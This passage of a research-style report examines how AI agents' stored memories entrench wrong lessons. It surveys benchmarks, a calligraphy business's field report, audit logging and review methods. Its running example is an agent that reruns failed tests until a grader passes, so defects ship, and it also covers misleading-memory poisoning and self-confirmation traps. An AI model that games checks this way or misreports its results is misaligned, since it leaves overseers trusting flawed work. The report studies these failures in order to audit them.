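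The P3 condition would also need to change. The original conversation is the ground truth for a planted fact, but the original episodes behind the rerun lesson record that rerunning worked. An agent that read them in full could therefore reach the same wrong conclusion, and the formulas would attribute the error to its use of the evidence. A further condition could supply the same episodes with corrected outcomes. If that fixed the agent's behaviour, the fault would lie with the grader.

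Finally, the researchers would need to run each simulation a second time, hiding from the agent the episodes that its own lesson influenced. If the habit grew more in the first run, the difference would be due to self-reinforcement. AgingBench already generates matched histories that differ in one respect, which is much of what this comparison requires.

### Feeding answers back for three rounds

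*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) feeds the agent's answers back into its memory. The memory starts with a mix of sound and misleading entries. Many of the misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a condition. For example, a note that a medicine relieves headaches might omit who shouldn't take it. The agent then handles three related requests, and the software stores each response before the next request. In half of the tests, a model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

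The benchmark has 108 cases that ask for advice in areas such as health and finance, and 83 that involve office-style work with tools. GPT-5.2 judges whether each response is unsafe. Its judgments matched human labels about 96% of the time, but this was checked on only 50 responses.

Xie and colleagues report that biased feedback makes agents steadily less safe. Unsafe responses did become more common over the rounds, but the researchers also ran some models without memory, and those results change how to interpret the increase. The table averages results for the models they tested both with and without memory, three on advice and two on tool work.

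| Share of unsafe responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no memory | 40% | 55% | 51% |
| Advice, misleading memory | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Advice, misleading memory and biased feedback | 79% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool work, no memory | 78% | 84% | 89% |
| Tool work, misleading memory | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Tool work, misleading memory and biased feedback | 78% | 84% | 90% |

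On advice, the misleading memory did a great deal of harm in the first round, but the harm didn't grow after that. The gap between agents with the memory and agents without it was 39 points in round 1 and 24 in round 3 (35 with biased feedback). The later requests were apparently just harder. On tool work, agents with no memory got worse at almost the same rate, so we can infer very little about memory from the decline over the rounds.

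The fairest test of reinforcement is to compare round 3 with and without the feedback, because the requests are the same. Across all nine models, biased feedback raised the share of unsafe responses by about 10 percentage points on advice and 6 on tool work. The deployment agent is in a similar situation, since a passing rerun works as immediate praise. (The paper's text gives a starting average of 71.6% with feedback, but its figures for the individual models average 75.4%, which makes the increase from the starting round smaller.) Three rounds are too few to show whether the effect would keep growing.

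The researchers also gave agents a tool for correcting their own memories. On advice tasks, where the agents could also search the web, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe share in round 3 fell from 55% to 14%. On tool tasks, without web search, it fell only from 84% to 63%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits Asadolahi and colleagues' finding that a checker does much better with outside evidence. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading entries over the rounds.

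### When the right answer reverses

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a lesson that used to be right becomes wrong. An agent has to pick a tool for each task and can store what worked. Each run has four phases of 40 tasks, and in one phase the accepted tool changes although the tasks look the same. During that phase, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with a memory that only adds entries, compared with 30.9% with no memory.

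The same memory did well in the other phases. A fixed program made the choices in this test instead of a language model, so that the researchers could isolate the memory's effect. The result shows that outdated entries can make a memory worse than having none, but not how often a real agent would follow them.

The general condition is simple. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves the outdated entry, η the chance that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. The memory does worse than no memory when

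ξη > b

If an agent retrieves the outdated entry half the time and follows it in 60% of those cases, it loses 30 points, so it would have to gain more than 30 points from the good entries for the memory to help overall.

More surprisingly, a store that replaced old entries with new ones also scored 21.0%. It saved only successes, so the outdated entry stayed until the software happened to succeed with a different tool. Rothschild's shop got stuck in much the same way.

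The system that the researchers propose, TEPA, scored 95.0% during the reversal. It counts how often evidence supports an entry (s) and how often it contradicts it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Once an entry has at least five observations, TEPA retires it if it falls below 0.3, moving it to an archive the agent doesn't retrieve from. TEPA also retires an entry after a bad run of recent results. Over all 160 tasks, TEPA led by only 16.7 points. The reversal phase alone contributed 18.5 points to that overall figure, so the simpler memory must have been slightly ahead across the remaining tasks.

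Rules like these work well for a sudden reversal, because failures arrive one after another. They would do little about the deployment agent's lesson. Even if someone told the system about every late defect, 85 good releases and 15 bad ones would give the lesson a reliability of 86/102, or 0.84. TEPA also has to identify when two entries are about the same thing, which is easy for a setting with one current value and much harder for free-text advice.

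Overwriting memories is also risky. *AMBER* (2026) compares a web-browsing agent that only adds to its notes with MemAgent, which overwrites its notes during a task. When a website rejected an action, MemAgent's notes still contained the error message two steps later in only 26% of cases. MemAgent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the other agent. These results cover steps within a single task, not months of work, but discarding corrections can clearly allow a wrong lesson to persist. TEPA avoids both problems by retiring an entry while keeping the evidence against it.

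### A record from a small business

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a report by a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that has for months run about a dozen specialised agents for jobs such as customer relations and data processing. Each agent reads a file of notes at the start of a session and adds to it at the end. The business says it ran no controlled test of harm, so some of its claims deserve more trust than others.

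Its counts of file sizes are the most reliable part. Nine agents loaded between 9 and 122 kilobytes of accumulated notes at every session, while three whose files the business had emptied loaded 2 or 3. The first search missed the largest file because it was in an unusual folder, so the business advises others to search by content instead of location. File size measures how much the agents read, not whether any of it did harm.

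The business does describe harm in a few selected cases. In the session when it emptied one agent's notes, the agent confidently gave the same outdated line from them as an answer three times, and each time someone had to check the original source to correct it. Another agent's notes shrank to 2 kilobytes, but a separate status file had grown to 66 kilobytes, with references to 144 past sessions. The business thinks the diary had moved from one file to the other. That may be right, but the report doesn't compare the status file's growth before and after the change.

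In the most interesting case, the problem seems to have reinforced itself. Over about 20 sessions, one agent's status file had turned into a log of the times people had corrected it, and the agent read this log before doing anything else. The owners found the agent hesitant and defensive, which they attributed to its reading about its failures. They kept correcting it for this behavior, which added more entries to the log.

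Every entry in that log could have been accurate. If the account is right, a set of true records can teach an agent a bad habit that none of them states, and a reviewer checking the entries one by one would find nothing to delete. But the agent might instead hesitate because its work is hard, which would also lead to more mistakes and more corrections. Paired runs with and without the log could show whether the log causes the hesitation.

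The business also has a working theory that agents write poor notes because they write them at the end of a session, when they have often taken in more than 300,000 tokens. It points out that this is also when the agent knows most about the session. To address the problem, it let a fresh session decide which notes to keep. It moved lasting lessons elsewhere before emptying the files, but 14 lessons that nobody had moved on then collected in a temporary holding area, so the same problem had started to recur there.

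Few of the other reports from real use offer much more control.

| Evidence from use | Strength | Comparison without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Calligraphy business, file sizes | Systematic count | None |
| Calligraphy business, stale answers and correction log | Selected cases | None |
| Arroyo, rising confidence score | Self-report on five incidents | None |
| GitHub, share of proposed changes merged | Company's summary of its own logs | 90% with memory, 83% without |

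GitHub's figures are the only ones here with a comparison, though a merge comes too early to reveal late defects.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a simulation, researchers know which answers are right and can rerun the same history with one thing changed. This let Zhu and colleagues trace the same wrong answer to retrieval in three systems and to writing in three others. The same analysis isn't possible from the calligraphy business's files, because nobody knows what its agents would have done with different notes.

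Simulated histories, however, are short. If one session counts as one task, the deployment agent gets through 50 sessions in a day and a half and 200 in six days. In 50 tasks it would use its lesson about five times, causing half an extra defect on average. Even a perfect simulation of this agent would probably end before anything looked wrong. The simulated work is also tidier than real work, because a user states a fact, a program later queries the agent for it, and no bug ticket arrives three weeks late.

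Reports from deployed agents include late tickets, staff changes and the lessons that agents actually wrote. But people tend to write up the striking cases, so the reports are a skewed sample. The business noticed an agent that sounded defensive. It would have been much less likely to notice one that quietly reran failed tests, because that agent would have seemed efficient.

The most useful way to combine simulations with field reports would be to test a real memory store under the controlled conditions that field reports lack. An operator could copy an agent's store after six months of work and use it for paired runs on tasks with known answers.

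### How often wrong lessons become entrenched

None of these simulations or reports measures how often wrong lessons become entrenched in use. AgingBench contains no lessons. MemEvoBench begins with misleading entries that the researchers planted, so it doesn't measure how often agents write their own. The calligraphy business measured size in kilobytes, not how many lessons were wrong. Someone may have measured the rate elsewhere, and companies that run agents at scale could do so from their own logs, but the evidence here doesn't support an estimate.

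Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions. This includes memories, permissions, unfinished commitments and anything else stored that can shape a later action. They find a related imbalance in the wider literature, where researchers concentrate on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information and pay less attention to controlling it or recovering when it is wrong. They call checking an item before storing it "the missing gate" and undoing its effects "the rarest capability". They also describe a danger very close to the deployment agent's, in which an agent draws a procedure from a single success and repeats it where it no longer fits.

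Ding and colleagues say their survey outlines the field and does not cover every paper. The imbalance also depends on how they classified the papers. They propose a pilot test that scores whether a system updates and repairs its stored information properly, instead of scoring only its answers. This is a sensible direction, but a system with every tool for repairing its memory can still keep a wrong lesson because nobody suspects it is wrong.

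To measure how often wrong lessons become entrenched, researchers would have to take a random sample of lessons from many working agents, use outside evidence to identify the wrong ones, and follow those for months. Suppose they checked 200 lessons, found 20 wrong, and saw five of those become entrenched. They would estimate the rate at 25%, but with only 20 wrong lessons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, they would need nearly 300 wrong lessons, which would mean checking almost 3,000 lessons at the same error rate.

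## What must be logged to trace a lesson

Suppose that in April an engineer begins to doubt the deployment agent's rerun lesson. To judge it, the engineer needs to know what the agent had seen when it wrote the lesson in January, and what has happened since then on tasks where it read the lesson. If the software didn't save this information at the time, much of it is probably gone. Build systems often delete old failure logs, and a later round of consolidation may have reworded the lesson.

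### A complete entry for the rerun lesson

The log needs an entry each time the agent creates, changes or deletes a lesson. For the rerun lesson, the log could look like this (the identifiers and dates are made up).

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Lesson and version | L-118, version 1 |
| Exact text | "Integration tests here are unreliable; rerun a failed test and continue if it passes" |
| Time | 14 January 2026, 02:10 UTC |
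| Operation and trigger | Created, nightly consolidation |
| Writer | Model M, release 2025-11, with consolidation prompt 7 |
| Source episodes | E-2041, E-2077, E-2102, E-2110, E-2111, E-2135 |
| Lessons in context | L-042, version 3: "Morning releases often hit a slow network" |
| Grader | Test suite, latest run, minutes after each release |
| Stated conditions | None |
| Store snapshot | S-0114 |

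The entry already contains two clues. The model had an older note about the slow network in its context, but the new lesson doesn't mention the network. The entry also lists "None" under stated conditions, and an auditor can easily search the whole store for that value to find lessons that may have lost a condition.

Logging the trigger is useful because a rewrite that follows a contradiction deserves more attention than one that only shortens the text. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (2025) describes a system for agents that build maps. The system logs each change to the map with the event that triggered it, such as a repair after a conflict, and the observation behind it.

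The log also needs an entry each time the agent reads from the store. This one is for a release in March.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task and episode | Release a checkout change, 3 March 2026, E-3406 |
| Store snapshot | S-0303 |
| Items retrieved | L-118, version 1; L-042, version 3 |
| What the agent did | Reran the failed test once; did not open the failure log |
| First outcome | Success, from the test suite, 3 March |
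| Late outcome | Defect: some customers charged twice. Ticket of 27 March; an engineer linked it to this release on 30 March |

Until the ticket arrives, the late outcome should be recorded as "not yet known", because an empty field is too easily counted as a success. When the ticket arrives, the software should add the late outcome beside the first one, not overwrite it. A round of consolidation on 10 March would have treated this episode as a success, and an auditor can't explain what the model wrote that night without knowing which outcome it was given.

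### Keeping old wordings, raw episodes and snapshots

Lam and colleagues write that memory in recent systems has become "a mutable asset" instead of an immutable log. An operator can have both by letting the agent edit its memory while a separate log keeps every version. The log needs the old versions because each outcome reflects only the wording in use at the time. If the agent adds "when the failure log shows a timeout" to its lesson in April, the defects from February count only against the old text. Without that text, an auditor would blame a lesson that is now correct. ExpeL's top entry had the opposite problem, since most of its votes were for earlier wordings.

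The agent shouldn't be able to edit this log or retrieve from it. If the agent could retrieve entries, the log would become another part of its memory, like the list of corrections that may have made the calligraphy business's agent hesitant.

Some formats protect a log by storing a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that these formats can show whether an entry has changed, but not whether its content is harmful. The rerun lesson would pass this check indefinitely, because nobody tampered with it. The paper also notes that current defences typically check an entry when the agent writes it and don't reassess it later. If a lesson's first bad result takes weeks to appear, the least evidence is available when the entry is written.

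Raw episodes matter because nobody can recover the missing condition from the lesson alone, just as Kwon's agents couldn't correct a total without the purchases behind it. With the six source episodes, an auditor can open the failure logs and count the timeouts. If all six failures were timeouts, the missing condition is fairly obvious. Each saved episode therefore has to include material the agent could have opened but didn't, such as the failure log.

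An auditor who wants to rerun the March release with and without L-118 needs a dated snapshot of the whole store. The history of that lesson isn't enough, because the other notes in the store can affect which ones the agent retrieves. The auditor also needs the search settings, the code as it stood on 3 March, and the same model. If the provider has retired that model, the rerun is only an approximation.

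Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system that takes such a snapshot at every write. It appends each change, e, to a permanent log, and defines version j of the store as

S(v_j) = snap(e₁, …, e_t)

where t is the number of the last change included. To return to a version, the software loads its snapshot and directs all later reads to it. A cheaper design would save a snapshot every week and replay the logged changes from there.

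The researchers tested whether an agent that had already processed a long conversation could answer as though the later part had never happened. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, scored by how much each answer overlapped with the correct one.

| How the agent went back | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information, memory unchanged | 2.3% |
| Same instruction, whole history in the prompt | 19.3% |
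| Search for relevant passages | 28.9% |
| Restored snapshot | 36.1% |

Telling a model to forget information is clearly no substitute for removing it. The system's seven-point lead over ordinary search is harder to interpret. The system used a plain-language request to choose which snapshot to restore, and it chose exactly the right one only 20.5% of the time on this benchmark. (On the other benchmark, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's table and 39.4% in its text.) Since most of the restored snapshots were wrong, the lead can't be due mainly to restoring the exact past state.

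An auditor can avoid that problem by using version numbers. A more serious problem is that ChronoMem deletes all later versions when it rolls back. An engineer who used it to undo the rerun lesson would also delete snapshots needed to study the lesson's effects, so the engineer should copy those snapshots before rolling back.

### Forty confirmations that aren't forty tests

The agent uses lesson L-118 about 100 times a month, so within two weeks forty successful episodes seem to confirm it. The read entries in the log show that the lesson was in context for all forty.

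The grader checks only the latest run, so any episode that followed the lesson to the end was certain to count as a success, whether the original failure came from a slow network or a real fault. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the probability of a success is 1 in both cases, so the forty successes do not support the lesson.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what justifies it. They note that a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing". The rerun lesson influenced the forty episodes, so counting them as support for the lesson gets the direction wrong.

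That leaves the six source episodes, which the agent produced before the lesson existed. They are better evidence, but they may not be independent of one another either. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the six failures came from the same few days of network trouble and ρ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), they count as about 1.7 independent observations. Chen and colleagues had to correct their own results in this way. They ran five models on the same nine topics, but the choice of topic affected the outcome so much that the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

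The same grader also passed the six source episodes. Those episodes show that a failed test here often passes on a second run, but there has been no real test of the lesson on whether it is safe to release afterwards.

Late outcomes make the forty episodes useful again, this time as a record of what happened when the agent followed the lesson. At a defect rate of 15%, about six of the forty releases will turn out to be faulty, compared with two at the old rate of 5%. If the true rate were still 5%, six or more faulty releases would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. This is a good reason to investigate but not proof, because the 5% was an average over all releases, and releases with a failed test may always have been riskier.

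An agent can also read a lesson without following it. Zhao and colleagues found agents that barely used the lessons they read. *Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you*, a blog post on coding agents' notes, warns that a saved file doesn't even prove that a given session read it. The entry for what the agent did helps show whether it followed the lesson. When counting support for a lesson, though, it is safer to treat every episode with the lesson in context as influenced by it. Claude Code loads the top of its main memory file into every session, so this rule could exclude from the count every episode since the agent wrote the lesson.

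### What current tools keep

Anthropic's hosted agents have a change record close to the write entry. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a version that the agent can't alter. *Memory Versions* lists what each version holds, including the text, a hash of it, the time, the kind of change, and the person, program or agent session that made the change. Versions remain after someone deletes the memory.

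Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promotes a way to tell which agent and session a memory came from. But the session that wrote a lesson may not be the one that supplied the evidence. A nightly job could have written the rerun lesson using evidence from six earlier releases. If a lesson came from Anthropic's dreaming feature, knowing the inputs could still leave as many as 100 sessions to check, of which perhaps six mattered.

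Reads are harder to reconstruct. The agent opens its memory with the same tools it uses for other files, so each read appears in the session's event stream as ordinary tool use. An operator has to find the events that accessed the memory folder, match each one to the version of the memory file that was current at the time, and add the task's outcome from another source.

i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory* puts the retention period for old versions at 30 days, with recent ones kept for longer. An operator who relied on this could easily lose the January wording before the April investigation. The versions also belong to a particular store and disappear if someone deletes that store. A dream writes its results to a new store, so an operator who tidies away the old one may delete the history of every lesson in it.

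Google's memory service for agents also keeps a revision for each change, by default for 365 days, which is long enough for most late defects. But according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the revisions remain available for at most 48 hours after someone deletes the memory. It is natural to delete a wrong lesson on finding it, but the auditor then has at most two days to export the evidence.

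*Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, a post on Google's developer forum, presents the feature as a way to tell whether a stored fact came from one chat or many. Version history alone can't show this, because ten revisions of a lesson may all come from a single episode. The log therefore needs a separate field for source episodes.

Research systems don't fill the gap yet. None of the benchmarks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They chose works by following citations from 15 starting papers, so they may have missed some.

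### Telling the agent where a lesson came from

Showing the agent some of this logged information might make it rely less on doubtful lessons. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the abstract of a conference talk, Argha, an engineer at the software company Arcade.dev, reports that a warning placed before stored text cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled tests. The warning was that another agent had written the text and that it might be out of date.

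That abstract is the most direct account of the result so far, but it omits the models, the number of trials, and what counted as contamination. The two figures are close to eight-ninths and three-ninths, so the sample may have been tiny, though this is only a guess. The talk, due in San Jose on 22–23 October, may clear this up. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which is fair if a third of the bad text still gets through.

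The result also concerns a general warning, not provenance. Argha's design includes a footer showing who wrote each item and when, but the abstract gives no separate result for it. The closest test of such labels is by Chen and colleagues, who found that in memory stores whose records were mostly false, marking a record's source made no difference unless the mark correlated with truth.

These findings needn't conflict. If the stored text in Argha's test was always bad, an agent that trusted all stored text less would look better. Shao and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a similar instruction in cases where the remembered habit was always harmful. In Chen and colleagues' stores, distrusting all of the agent's own records would have discarded good evidence too.

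The deployment agent is in that second situation. Suppose a warning made it ignore the rerun lesson on two-thirds of its 100 monthly test failures. The ten extra defects a month would fall to about three. But the agent would also investigate about 57 of the 85 harmless timeouts, so its owners might soon remove the warning. A fair test of any label must measure how often the agent follows good lessons as well as how often it follows bad ones, and Argha's abstract reports only one of these rates.

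A more specific label might work better, such as "based on six failures, all network timeouts; late defects not yet known". It shows when the lesson is likely to hold, so it is more likely than the author's name to correlate with whether the lesson is true. None of these tests tried this kind of label.

### Storage, deletion and files outside the log

Storage is the smallest burden of logging. Anthropic limits a store to 2,000 memories of 100 kB each, or 200 MB in total. If the deployment agent filled its store and wrote to it on each of its 12,000 tasks a year, saving a full snapshot at every write would take 2.4 TB a year. Weekly snapshots and a log of the changes would need less than 12 GB. Raw episodes of 300,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, would add around 14 GB.

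Privacy is a bigger problem, because a failure log from a checkout page may contain customers' names and orders. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and every snapshot is another copy to search. Anthropic lets operators redact an old version, which blanks its text, file path, size and hash. Removing the hash makes sense because someone could otherwise guess a short text, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

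Erasure removes less from the log if the operator separates personal details from the facts an audit needs. Before erasing the text of E-2041, for example, the software could record that the failure was a timeout and that the rerun passed. The links between episodes and lessons would survive, so an auditor could still use them to find a lesson's descendants. Nobody could check the timeout against the original text any more, so the operator should mark such fields as unverifiable.

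The log also covers only the files that someone connected to it. *Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you* describes a version-controlled record of project decisions and a July check of what Claude Code had saved outside it. The first folder held 17 memory files, and a wider search found 18 more in five other folders. Many were duplicates or pointers to the main record, but some held useful material that existed nowhere else. These files were all on one person's computer, but the calligraphy business had a similar surprise with its largest file. Before trusting the log to be complete, an auditor should list every file that the agent can read at the start of a session.

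### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention memory stores or require anything as detailed as the entries above.

Article 15(4) comes closer to the rerun lesson. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, and requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. It is debatable whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory store "continues to learn", but its outputs do become inputs to its later work, which is the risk the provision describes.

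Both duties fall mainly on providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name. Organisations that use such a system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so these rules would not normally cover an agent that releases software for a web shop.

The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law.

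## Reading the memory: review by people and by models

An auditor with a good log can begin by reading the lessons. This needs no test environment and can expose a bad lesson on the day the agent writes it, weeks before any late defects appear. But the auditor sees only the text and the records behind it, and can easily miss the bad lessons if most lessons in the store are fine.

### Four questions to ask about a lesson

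The first thing to look for is a missing condition, because most of the wrong lessons that last are probably rules that have lost a condition. Words like "always", "never" and "here" are useful warning signs because they often appear where a condition should be.

The reviewer should also look for other entries that contradict the lesson and compare the lesson with its source episodes, which may cover far fewer situations than it does.

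A written rule is easier to overlook when it creates a hot stove effect, stopping the agent from gathering evidence against the rule. For example, an agent that obeys "Don't use the staging server, it's unreliable" will never find out that someone has repaired the server.

Here is the checklist applied to the deployment agent's rerun lesson, L-118.

| Question | Answer for L-118 |
|---|---|
| Does it say when it applies? | No. |
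| Do the source episodes support all of it? | No. They show six failed tests that passed on a second run, not that the releases were sound or that other tests fail for the same reason. |
| Does another entry contradict it? | Not outright, but L-042 mentions a slow network, which suggests a narrower rule. |
| Would following it hide the evidence against it? | Yes. After a passing rerun, the agent goes ahead without opening the failure log. |

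This is enough to hold the lesson back, but it doesn't prove the lesson wrong. A reviewer might open the six failure logs and find six network timeouts. But even if 39% of test failures came from real faults, six timeouts in a row would turn up about 5% of the time, so six logs can't rule out a share much higher than the actual 15%. The reviewer also can't tell from reading whether the agent would rerun tests without the lesson, or whether the releases that followed it were sound.

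The reviewer can still narrow the lesson to what the six episodes support, which is rerunning a test after a network timeout. The agent may apply even the narrower lesson too widely, as Liang and colleagues found with narrowly worded notes.

### How many lessons to read

If a share *p* of the lessons is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one wrong lesson is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

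If 1% of the lessons are wrong, a random sample needs 299 lessons to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. This assumes a very large store. For a store of 2,000 lessons with 20 wrong, about 277 would be enough. Reviewing 299 lessons takes about 15 hours at three minutes each, including a look at the source episodes.

The reviewer then has to recognise the wrong lesson, and if they do so with probability *r*, *p* in the formula becomes *pr*. A reviewer who recognises 70% of wrong lessons needs a sample of 427 for a 95% chance of catching one, and a reviewer who recognises half needs 598.

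Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many lessons are wrong, but a poor way to find the one doing the most damage. In a store of 2,000, a sample of 299 has only a 15% chance of including the rerun lesson. To find harmful lessons sooner, the auditor can rank them by expected cost:

priority = uses per month × chance that a use goes wrong × cost when it does

The retrieval log shows how many times a lesson was used, but the auditor has to guess the chance of it going wrong. The lesson's breadth is a reasonable guide, because a broad lesson applies in more situations where it might fail. The figures in this table are invented.

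| Lesson | Uses a month | Chance of going wrong | Cost each time | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the short commit-message format" | 900 | 1% | 1 | 9 |
| "Rerun a failed test and continue if it passes" | 100 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| "Small database changes don't need a backup" | 2 | 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Ranking by use alone would put these three in exactly the wrong order. But a priority score depends on guesses, so a harmful lesson that everyone assumes is harmless will stay at the bottom. It makes sense for reviewers to spend most of their time on the top-ranked lessons and the rest on a random sample. If they find serious errors among the low-ranked lessons in the sample, the guesses need revising.

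### Comparing with a fixed older version

Reading only what changed each week saves a lot of time, but it can miss a slow shift. For example, an engineer might correct the rerun lesson in April, and consolidation might then reword it every month.

| Month | Wording |
|---|---|
| April | "If the failure log shows a network timeout, rerun the test; otherwise investigate" |
| May | "If a test fails because of the network, rerun it; otherwise investigate" |
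| June | "Test failures are usually network problems; rerun first, then investigate if needed" |
| July | "Rerun failed tests first; investigate if they fail again" |

Anyone who compares the July version of the memory with the April version can see that the condition is gone and the original fault is back, even though each edit looks like harmless tidying.

A store can also shift without any single entry changing much. If the number of entries that recommend rerunning tests grows from two to fifteen over six months, each addition may look reasonable at the time. Comparing the whole store with the version from six months earlier makes the growth obvious.

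The older version has to be one that somebody has checked. L-118 lacked its condition from the start, so comparing it with the January copy would not reveal the omission. When a reviewer approves an improvement, updating only that entry in the reference copy is safer than replacing the whole copy, which would also bring in every unnoticed change.

### How well memory systems notice contradictions

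A memory system that flagged its own contradictions would save the reviewer a lot of work. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on the simulated histories of 12 users, each with about 52 conversations. Some facts changed, such as where a user lived. Others, such as a birthplace, stayed the same, but a later conversation stated them wrongly. Some preferences were conditional, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

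The first three columns of results show how often each system answered correctly. For preferences, the question named the preference and asked when it applied. The last column shows how often each system, when asked directly, recognised that its history contained a false contradiction.

| System | Changed facts | Falsely contradicted facts | Conditions of preferences | Contradiction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
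| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 25% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 15% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 7% |

None of the six systems detected more than about a quarter of the contradictions. Memobase often answered correctly without detecting the contradiction, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a system has dealt with a conflict. All six answered less accurately when 20 to 25 conversations separated the conflicting statements than when 5 to 10 did.

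The results leave open whether models can detect a contradiction when given both statements. The recognition score covers contradictions anywhere in the history, and the search may have returned only one of the two statements. The calligraphy business cites the score as a failure to notice conflicts in retrieved memory, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The systems also ran on a small model, listed in the paper as gpt-5.0-mini. Nearly all the scores for contradicted facts are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that they are based on few questions and that the differences between the best systems mean little.

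The column on conditions matters most for lessons. Four systems usually kept the link between a preference and its condition, while LangMem and Memobase usually lost it. Tao and colleagues tested facts about users rather than lessons, but an operator could run the same check on a sample of conditional rules before choosing a memory system.

An auditor looking for contradictions should put the relevant entries side by side. A store of 2,000 entries contains nearly two million pairs, so it helps to group the entries by subject first and compare only within each group.

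### Separating the agent that acts from the one that writes

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Reflection*, 2026) study the review of lessons before they are stored. They define a "self-confirmation trap" as an error that an agent makes during a task and then endorses in a stored lesson. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder the steps and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment.

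The definition requires both a lesson that recommends or justifies the original action and rules or feedback showing that the action was wrong. It excludes accurate records of failures. It also excludes errors that first appear when a model writes the lesson, which rules out many overgeneralised lessons.

Their remedy, Execute–Distill–Verify (EDV), divides the work among three models. Two of them attempt the same task twice each, without seeing the other's work. The third compares the four attempts, proposes one to three lessons, and says when each applies. The two models that did the task then vote separately, and EDV stores a lesson only if both approve it. The researchers froze the finished memory and gave it to a single model.

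The table gives average success on simulated airline, retail and telecom service tasks. "Familiar" tasks are ones the agents also used to build the memory. To measure the trap rates, three people read lessons from retail tasks that had at least one failed attempt. They did not know which method had produced each lesson.

| Method | Lessons that were traps | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new tasks |
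|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Agent writes lessons from its own attempt | 22% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts by one model | 11% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Lessons that an agent wrote from a single attempt of its own were almost useless on new tasks. EDV did best throughout, and led on separate tests of web navigation and tool use. The trap rates are less certain because the paper doesn't report how many lessons the raters read. If they read 100 lessons per method, the difference between 11% and 5% could easily be chance, but the difference between 22% and 5% probably wouldn't be.

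Zhu and colleagues also tested the reviewers on a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct. Alone, one reviewer rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and the other rejected 68%. Requiring both to approve each lesson rejected 88% of the wrong ones, but also 18% of the correct ones. These percentages fit a set of 125 lessons in which 3 of the 25 wrong ones got through both reviewers. If the set was that small, the true rejection rate for wrong lessons with both reviewers could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

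If the two reviewers' mistakes had been independent, about 13% of wrong lessons would have passed both (0.40 × 0.32). The actual figure was 12%, which is encouraging, but three lessons are too few to show that the reviewers make different mistakes.

The stored traps affected the agent's behaviour. On selected new tasks where the agent retrieved one, it repeated the error in 50% of 60 attempts and completed the task in 40%. When the researchers removed the lesson, the error rate fell to 30% and task success rose to 55%. When they corrected the lesson instead, the error rate fell to 20% and task success rose to 65%.

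Further tests on familiar retail tasks show where EDV's advantage came from.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 82.2% |
| EDV without the vote | 87.1% |
| EDV with one model in every role | 86.6% to 87.1% |
| Full EDV | 88.6% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts | 86.0% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts, with a vote added | 86.4% |

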